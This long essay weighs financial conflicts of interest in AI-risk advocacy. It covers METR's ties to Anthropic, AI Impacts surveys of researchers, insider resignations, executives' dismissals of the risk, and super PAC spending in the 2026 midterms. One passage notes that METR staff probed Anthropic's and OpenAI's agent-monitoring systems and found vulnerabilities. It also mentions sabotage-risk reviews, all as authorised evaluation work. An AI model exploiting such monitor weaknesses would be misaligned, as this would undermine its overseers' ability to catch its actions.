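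METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies normally charge for them. Free tokens for testing a company's model are hard to object to, since the company would otherwise be charging METR to inspect it. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, which makes them more like a donation. METR doesn't publish their value, and it should, so that readers can judge how much it would lose if a company stopped providing them.

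### How METR compares with a financial auditor

Closeness to AI companies may threaten METR's independence more than money does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees.

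Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict. METR's disclosure doesn't say whether any of its reviewers have been in that position. American rules also bar auditors of public companies from owning shares in their clients and require the lead partner to hand over each client after five years, to keep a working relationship from turning into loyalty. AI evaluators have no equivalent legal rules.

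Companies pay the accounting firms that audit them, but Anthropic doesn't pay METR, so METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than an auditor. Anthropic does pay Accenture, so Accenture's position is closer to an auditor's. Accounting firms work to published standards, however, and can lose their licences if they ignore them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation.

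The biggest difference is that the law requires a public company to have an audit, so if it dismisses one auditor it has to hire another, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had never meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's description of METR as a check on his company than to METR's description of itself.

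A month after Gyges's article, Anthropic gave METR more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company provided six METR employees with hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove some information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

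The right to publish is an improvement, because if a company can suppress bad reviews, the good ones are worthless as evidence. METR also has more money for staff than it did, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a round of hiring. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. Six people who share an office with Anthropic's staff will probably also make friends there, a problem that auditor rotation is supposed to limit in accounting.

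### Which way does the interest point?

If a new law slowed AI development and reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, a foundation with 0.8% of the company would lose about $770 million at the May valuation. Moskovitz's foundation therefore has a financial reason to prefer mild reports about Anthropic and weak limits on AI, but critics usually accuse the groups it supports of exaggerating the danger.

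Some warnings about AI could raise the value of the shares, for example by making Claude look powerful or by leading to rules that hold back Anthropic's competitors. A demand that everyone stop building more capable models would lower their value. A donor who owns AI shares and funds that kind of campaign is acting against a financial interest, which makes the donor's concern more believable.

According to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy has mostly taken a different approach from groups that campaign for pauses, funding alignment research instead, including at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. That choice would suit a shareholder, but it would also suit someone with no shares who thought technical research was more likely than a campaign to prevent a catastrophe.

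People within the movement worry more about leniency toward AI companies than about exaggeration. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a "real risk" that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

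*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a member of the same community, complains that METR and similar organisations "consistently avoid mentioning extinction risks". That is a little unfair to METR, whose mission statement warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. But an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has a reason to choose mild words, even if none of its donors own shares.

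Bass's theory requires Tarbell to frighten the public with exaggeration while METR reassures it with lenient reviews of Anthropic. This is possible, because someone can sell both a problem and its solution. But the theory fits any review METR might publish, since Bass could say that a harsh one feeds the alarm and a mild one protects the shares. His case would be more convincing if he said in advance what an honest METR would report.

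### What METR has found

METR has published results that suited neither AI companies nor the people who warn about AI risk. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. This was awkward for companies that sell programming tools and for anyone arguing that AI would soon speed up its own development. METR considers that speed-up one of the most important dangers to track, but still published the result. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The result is now out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data on how AI accelerates software developers.

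METR has also criticised Anthropic directly. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The companies had agreed to these tests, and they can benefit from learning about flaws they can fix. Telling a company that it should not use a model at all would take more independence.

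METR comes closest to this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could judge what had been left out of the public version.

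METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe from models that automate research. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. An appendix explains how the two differ, so readers can see where METR changed its assessment. This makes it harder for a company to soften a review in private.

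In late October, according to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method behind a newer Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. People who trust METR will think it carefully separated a weak argument from a false conclusion, while others will think it criticised the details and approved the result. The record so far doesn't show who is right, because if catastrophes are rare, even a careless evaluator who called every model safe would usually look right. A model that METR considered too dangerous would be a much better test, especially if Anthropic disagreed.

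### Measuring a funding effect

No study appears to have measured a funding effect in research on AI risk. The Cochrane review of drug trials could compare thousands of studies of similar questions, but work on AI risk consists of forecasts, arguments, experiments and policy proposals, which are much harder to compare. Weiss-Blatt's map and Bass's post trace the funding, but neither measures what would have happened without it.

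A useful study would need a record of what applicants thought before the funder decided. Suppose 80% of grantees and 50% of rejected applicants consider existential risk serious. If the figures were already 80% and 50% before the decision, the funder selected people who already agreed. If both groups started at 50%, the grants, or something that came with them such as new colleagues, changed people's minds.

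The fairest study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been similar beforehand. Funders would have to share rejected applications with the researchers. People who don't know which applicants received money should then rate the applicants' later work on its choice of questions and how well its conclusions match its results, as well as its level of alarm. The study should also include researchers funded by AI companies, who may have the opposite bias.

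There may be too few researchers for such a study. It would need nearly 400 people with grants and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who consider the risk serious, at the usual 5% significance threshold. For a rise to 70%, fewer than 100 in each group would do. A study of applicants who narrowly won or missed a grant could probably detect a large effect, but it might miss one the size of Cochrane's.

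The influence of funding would be easier to study among evaluators than among forecasters, because two teams with different funders could test the same model without seeing each other's conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, which rules out an otherwise obvious pair.

It would be best to start soon, while researchers can still record opinions from before the next wave of money. Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly decisions includes, in Mowshowitz's summary, a recent "5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund". If that means 5% of the company, it would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation valuation, many times the total donations that Weiss-Blatt counted. Any AI risk group that came to rely on that fund would depend on Anthropic's share price, much as Bass said METR did.

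## Do people outside the companies and the funded community share the concern?

If people warn about AI mainly because it pays, researchers with no job at a frontier developer and no grant for work on AI risk should be much less worried than those who have either. The best evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Many outside researchers take the danger seriously, but most are less alarmed than the best-known advocates. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander overstates their concern when he uses the latest survey to argue that experts without ties to the big companies are "just as concerned" as experts with them.

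### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they have shown any interest in risk. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its fourth survey, which dates from December 2024, with results published in September 2026. Grace's team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the findings. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents.

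The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version limited to the next 100 years, and others got one about humans failing to control advanced AI. The median answer to the main question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

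The table shows how the median has changed. The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which asked about an "extremely bad" outcome and gave human extinction as an example. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

| Survey | Respondents | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
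| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question |

Researchers were already giving answers of this size in 2016, before Anthropic or ChatGPT existed, so the companies' recent publicity can't have created the concern. The rise from 5% to 10% on the general question between 2023 and 2024 is harder to interpret, because AI improved a great deal in that time, but the response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, and a somewhat different group may have answered.

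Someone can give disaster a 10% chance and still be optimistic about AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Most respondents were unsure, and few seemed convinced of either extreme.

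They also disagreed about what to do. In 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Support for more safety research predates the present dispute. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted more of it, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. That paper defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher could support more safety research without fearing extinction.

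Alexander is also comparing answers to different questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The researchers' 10% has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so Hubinger's forecast is far more alarming even though the numbers look alike.

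### Could the surveys overstate the concern?

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 10%, so the people who didn't respond could have changed its results. When AI Impacts posted the results on a forum for effective altruists, one reader objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey.

In the 2024 results, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 34% of the researchers invited. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would make up about 26%. A bias that large would turn the reported majority into a minority, but a quarter of published AI researchers would still be a lot of people.

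Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is smaller than this. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Her best evidence is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Enthusiasm for the cause is unlikely to have drawn them in. Some of the biases she measured would lower the survey's estimates. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities.

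The split between academia and industry is less informative than it sounds. In 2023, the median answer in both groups was at least 5%, but the two medians could still differ considerably. "Industry" also covers far more than frontier developers. Staff at those developers are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey because their employers now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. This makes the survey a poor guide to what Anthropic's employees think but a better one to what outsiders think. Outsiders have interests too. An academic who has spent 20 years on AI has reason to believe that it is important and to doubt that governments should stop it.

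AI Impacts is part of the AI safety community. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, and noticed no systematic difference in response rates. The *FAQ* answers a question about bias to please funders but does not name any funders. Grace argues that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to flatter anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 to reduce bias by paying respondents and then introduce bias deliberately.

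The second point is fair. The questions have hardly changed since 2016, so she can't easily have adjusted them to suit a later donor. The first point is less reassuring, because money may be easy to find when donors like the survey questions.

In another survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. AI Impacts criticises that survey for its 4% response rate and its opaque selection of respondents, though AI Impacts runs a competing survey and so is not a neutral judge. The two results don't contradict each other, because the surveys asked different questions. A person can think existential risk has a substantial probability and still name something else as their main concern.

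The AI Impacts survey shows the same ordering of dangers. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents in 2024 thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Critics and advocates can both be right, because most researchers worry more about present or near-term harms and most also don't consider extinction a negligible risk.

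### How much the percentages mean

People find it hard to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. In 2023, one of the narrower versions of the extinction question got a median answer of 10%, while the general version got 5%. The narrower versions covered only catastrophes within 100 years or from a loss of control. The general version includes all of those, so its probability can't be lower. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the answers are clearly rough.

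Grace discusses a more worrying 2023 result by Karger and colleagues. They gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million, which few people would consider an urgent problem.

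She replies that the effect has turned up only once, and that somebody who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher answers, and they would probably have noticed if their number was absurdly large. These points are reasonable, but they show only that the respondents meant what they wrote, not that anyone can estimate the risk to within a factor of ten. Grace herself says the forecasts aren't very reliable.

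The surveys are more useful as evidence against the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, because the forecasts don't have to be accurate to disprove it. In 2024, roughly 760 published researchers, none of them selected by a donor or company, gave a probability of at least 10%.

Newer data on researchers' views are limited. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted in early October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample was small, and Cybernews ran the poll a few weeks after a wave of widely reported resignations and warnings.

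### Professional forecasters and the public

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special skill at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks the same questions of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and the public. Superforecasters are a useful comparison because their reputations depend on accurate forecasts, whatever happens to AI.

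In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds of this by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. At least on this measure, the expectation of rapid progress isn't limited to people who build or study AI for a living.

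This supports the urgency of the warnings more than their content, because a model that can do a day's programming isn't necessarily dangerous. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Critics of the companies can cite this gap as a sign that executives exaggerate, but it could also arise because executives have seen models that outsiders haven't.

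Many members of the public share the concern. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, September 2026) reports a poll for Politico in six Western countries, in each of which more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would do so.

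These polls matter to politicians, but they add little evidence that the danger is real, because hardly anyone outside the field has examined it independently. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many were presumably repeating, in good faith, what they had heard from the people whose motives are in dispute.

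### How a belief can spread without bribery

People who come to hear about AI risk are much more worried than AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of the risk between 40% and 60% before the event began. Researchers who were asked a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap largely to self-selection, and also to the change in wording and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

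Someone who joins the AI safety community will mostly meet people who already share its concern. A student might read about the risk on a forum, go to a conference, make friends there and hear about a job through them. People who write thoughtful posts about the danger earn a reputation, which helps them get better jobs. A student who finds the arguments weak will probably do something else, so the community loses a critic without anyone silencing them. After a few years, members may take their agreement as evidence that the argument is right, even though many of them learned it from the same few writers. This can happen even if everyone is sincere and no donor has asked for anything.

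Such a process could sustain a false belief for a long time, particularly if outsiders rarely check the work, as Navaie's small pilot suggested. Only one of the ten alignment papers he assessed met his standard for transparency. But nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length, which is unusual for a closed sect.

Close networks also form around correct ideas. Virologists go to the same conferences, cite each other and hire each other's students, and people who think viruses are harmless seldom join them. So the existence of a network is very weak evidence for or against its central belief. It matters more whether people outside the network reach the same view. In the surveys, even researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, which supports the community's case. They might have picked up the number from the news, but the median was the same in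 the 2016 survey, when far fewer people had heard of the community.

The surveys also show that the community's most worried members are unusual. Palisade Research has published 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed with current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Only about a quarter of the researchers surveyed in 2024 put the risk at 25% or higher. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

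### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time, and he has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Scott Alexander lists him on Astral Codex Ten among experts with no affiliation to a major AI company, though this became true only when he left Google. His departure is still informative, because he kept warning about AI after Google stopped paying him. A warning is more persuasive when the speaker gives something up to make it, but Alexander doesn't mention any money that Hinton lost by leaving, so his case is better evidence of independence than of sacrifice. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on deep learning, also began warning about AI risk that year. Yann LeCun, the third winner, isn't worried.

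Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a clause that would have barred him from criticising the company. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. His sincerity should be judged by what he stood to lose when he decided, whether or not he lost it. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and he now runs a non-profit that warns about AI. A public critic needs the freedom to criticise, so his refusal was also a condition of his next career.

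Others have left more quietly. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

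Giving up money is good evidence that a speaker isn't motivated by money. But people also want status, interesting work and the approval of their friends, and a former insider who warns of catastrophe can get all of these. Others act purely from conviction, but people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. A sacrifice is therefore much better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right.

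The public also hears about only some departures. Suppose 5,000 people have worked on frontier models and 1% of them are convinced the work will end in disaster. If those 50 all resigned in protest, newspapers could interview them, while the other 4,950 would make no news. Fifty resignations would look impressive even though almost everyone with the same information disagreed.

### The case of Jacob Coxon

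Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. SmarterArticles describes him as a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Within days his critics had listed reasons to distrust him, most of which appear in an article by Townhall (2026), a conservative site that opposes heavy regulation of AI.

The first concerns Coxon's experience. Townhall reports that he had spent years at OpenAI but less than two months at Anthropic. Part of the evidence is a photograph of him at a conference on 8 July, which the commentator Jordan Schachtel cited when he withdrew his own earlier correction. If the claim is true, Coxon had little time to learn how Anthropic's leaders make decisions, and his statement that the company wasn't acting responsibly deserves less weight. His short time there matters less for what he said about OpenAI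 or the technology.

Coxon's short stay also affects how much he gave up by leaving. Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in equity, while Coxon has said that he left before any of it vested, or became his. Both can be true, because he gave up pay that he would have earned by staying. When he left, Anthropic had already begun preparing to go public, and its valuation rose by more than half between May and November. But nobody can say whether "millions" is right without knowing how many shares Anthropic had promised him.

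His critics also found that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, under a programme for people interested in the long-term future. This is a good reason not to count him as someone outside the funded community. But it is poor evidence that the money bought his opinion, since $20,000 four years earlier is very little compared with the salary and shares he gave up. The foundation also owns Anthropic stock, so attacking Anthropic weeks before the flotation would more likely have hurt the foundation's financial interests than served them.

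The remaining suspicion is that somebody organised the publicity. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, so he had obviously prepared his announcement. His X account had attracted almost no attention before, but within 15 minutes of his post, Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin and Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had all shared it. Max Nadeau, who works on grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, was the 14th person to share it. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center called it the start of a sophisticated and well-funded public relations operation. Coxon answered "Not at all" when the television presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties.

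The early reposts suggest that Coxon had friends in the AI safety movement, or at least that people there were paying attention. Some of them may have known in advance, or they may have seen the newspaper story, since following such news is part of their work. None of this shows that anyone paid him, wrote his statement or persuaded him to resign. Evidence of that would be a contract, a draft written by someone else or a job promised to him before he left.

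Even if there was a plan, we could infer little from it about his honesty. A sincere employee who thought his company was endangering everyone would want as many people as possible to hear about it, and would probably call a newspaper and tell a few sympathetic friends. Someone in a staged campaign would do the same. But the publicity does mean that the reposts shouldn't count as separate endorsements, and that the size of his audience reflects how well the message spread. Townhall accepts that its findings don't necessarily disprove what he said.

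According to the Los Angeles Times, Coxon also said that the developers of AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This part of his statement depended most on his word, but the core of it no longer depends on him alone. Hubinger backed him while still working at Anthropic, and Turner described the same fear among researchers he knew. Coxon's résumé, scholarship and friends are not evidence of whether the fear is justified.

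## Who gains from dismissing the risk?

Companies that sell AI, or the chips and computing power it runs on, usually earn more if governments don't regulate them. Their executives therefore have a reason to call the danger exaggerated, and their statements deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's or Coxon's.

### What the heads of the largest companies said

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected public statements by technology executives for Obsolete. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had outperformed the American stock market since the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia's market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Lovely argued that if talk of extinction served the industry, the leaders of these companies should have been spreading it most loudly. Most of them dismissed or avoided the idea.

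Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and his successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised AI's benefits in a 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. In 2026 he called the warnings "made up", according to The Dossier.

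Some of these statements are weaker denials than they seem. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he said only that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk, which leaves open whether later systems could. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accepts in private that AI could kill everyone but considers efforts to prevent this "sentimental nonsense".

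There were exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, as did Bill Gates, who no longer had a formal role at the company. Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS the downside was that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. In a voice-over, the interviewer took him to mean control over false information and fake images. Lovely found this interpretation hard to reconcile with the rest of Pichai's answer.

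### Different businesses have different interests

Lovely's argument assumes that if warnings helped one large technology company, they would help the others. But the companies make money in different ways.

| Business | What it could gain from talk of extinction | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, such as Nvidia | More orders, if investors conclude that AI is very powerful | Sales, if governments slow training or restrict exports |
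| Cloud provider, such as Amazon | More rent from AI developers that raise money | The same rent, if training slows |
| Open-weight developer, such as Meta in 2024 | Very little | Permission to release its models |
| Seller of closed models, such as Anthropic | A reputation for powerful products, and perhaps rules that hold back rivals | Revenue, if the rules delay its own models |

Nvidia sells to every developer, so it gains nothing when a rule favours one over another. Huang would have reason to deny the danger even if the warnings greatly helped OpenAI, so his denials are poor evidence about whether the warnings help it. The same is true of Zuckerberg's dismissals and Anthropic.

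Microsoft could benefit from both positions. A reader's comment under Lovely's article quotes *Open (For Business)*, a paper on the economics of open AI. The paper points out that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lobbied against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that developers should not release models above a certain capability. Nadella could profit from any advantage that talk of extinction brought OpenAI without talking about it himself.

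Lovely's evidence is strong against the claim that the technology industry as a whole promotes fear of extinction, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a few sellers of closed models do. His observation that Altman and Amodei became more optimistic in public as their companies grew is more useful for judging that narrower claim than anything Huang or Bezos said.

### What a reassurance is worth

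Zuckerberg's reported behaviour in private shows that concern about regulation can motivate reassurances about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 and brought several Facebook researchers to help persuade him to tone down his warnings. The book says Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. He may also have thought that Musk was wrong, and someone who considers a fear hysterical would naturally want it to stop before it led to bad laws.

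Such a reassurance should barely change a listener's mind, because an executive is almost as likely to give it when the danger is real as when it is not. Suppose an executive would dismiss the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 95% of the time if it were not. A listener who had put the chance of real danger at 20% should lower it to about 19% after hearing the dismissal. If the same executive admits that the danger is real, the listener should raise it to about 33%, because that admission is twice as likely when the danger exists. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a listener learns more from Scott's signature than from Nadella's lack of worry.

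Some people gain both from warning about AI and from urging its development. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has called AI an existential risk, by which he mainly means that people could use it to kill very large numbers of others. He also wants the United States to race China to human-level AI. Lovely connects these positions to Schmidt's long involvement with the American defence establishment, which treats a frightening technology as a reason to spend more on it.

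### David Sacks and Yann LeCun

Sacks, who accused wealthy donors of buying public distrust of AI, is a venture capitalist. Roytburg reports that he has close ties to Silicon Valley investors and has long pushed for an approach to AI that suits the industry. His firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately respond to her request for comment. His background suggests that any financial interest he has would favor dismissing the risk, but the size of that interest depends on which AI investments he and his firm kept while he advised the president. A critic of Sacks should have to produce figures for those investments, just as Bass had to for Moskovitz's Anthropic shares.

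Even if Sacks held large stakes, he could be right that a few donors pay for much of the work on AI risk. Weiss-Blatt's research independently supports that part of his accusation.

LeCun is a harder case because he has expertise that Sacks lacks. Lovely describes him as one of the loudest proponents of the theory that AI companies spread fear to capture their regulators. Facebook employed him when Zuckerberg brought him and other researchers to the meeting with Musk, and as Meta it went on to oppose restrictions on open-weight models, so his theory suited his employer. But LeCun also gives technical reasons for his opinion, which readers can assess without trusting him. His accusation about other companies' motives relies more on his own judgement, so his employment matters more there.

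### Money in the 2026 elections

Donations are easier to trace than motives because American super PACs must report who funds them. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The first large AI super PAC was Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties, oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, and align itself with Sacks's position on regulation. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that almost all of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March 2026 came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to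 US political group* notes that Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, so all the main donors had a stake in OpenAI.

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action, a non-profit with affiliated super PACs, to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The company says the money can't be used to influence the election of any candidate.

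Anthropic was slow to make that restriction public. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that newspapers widely assumed the February gift would pay for campaign advertising, and that neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thinks the ambiguity helped Public First look like a match for its richer opponent.

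The restriction also has less effect than it seems to. Under the usual interpretation of tax rules, a non-profit of this kind has to keep election work below half of its spending, so each dollar Anthropic gives for public education can let the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's staff can also donate personally. Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that much of the $3.4 million the committee raised that spring came from Anthropic executives and employees.

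Both networks also include a group that doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors either, according to Citation Needed.

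The table compares what the two sides spent. CNBC took the figures up to 20 October from official filings, and UA.News reported them in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The rest come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which gives Public First's own figure for its total.

| | For lighter rules (Leading the Future) | For stricter rules (Public First and its allies) |
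|---|---|---|
| Congressional primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted stricter rules spent more, which counts against describing it as poorly funded compared with the industry. The success rates don't show which side had more influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

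The largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee allied with Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks then cut back sharply, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races.

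The victory may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected strongly. The group had announced $140 million in commitments. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* puts its receipts at just under $76 million by 14 October, so it had raised less than $500,000 since March. The employees' objection is evidence about motives, because lighter rules would probably have made their shares more valuable.

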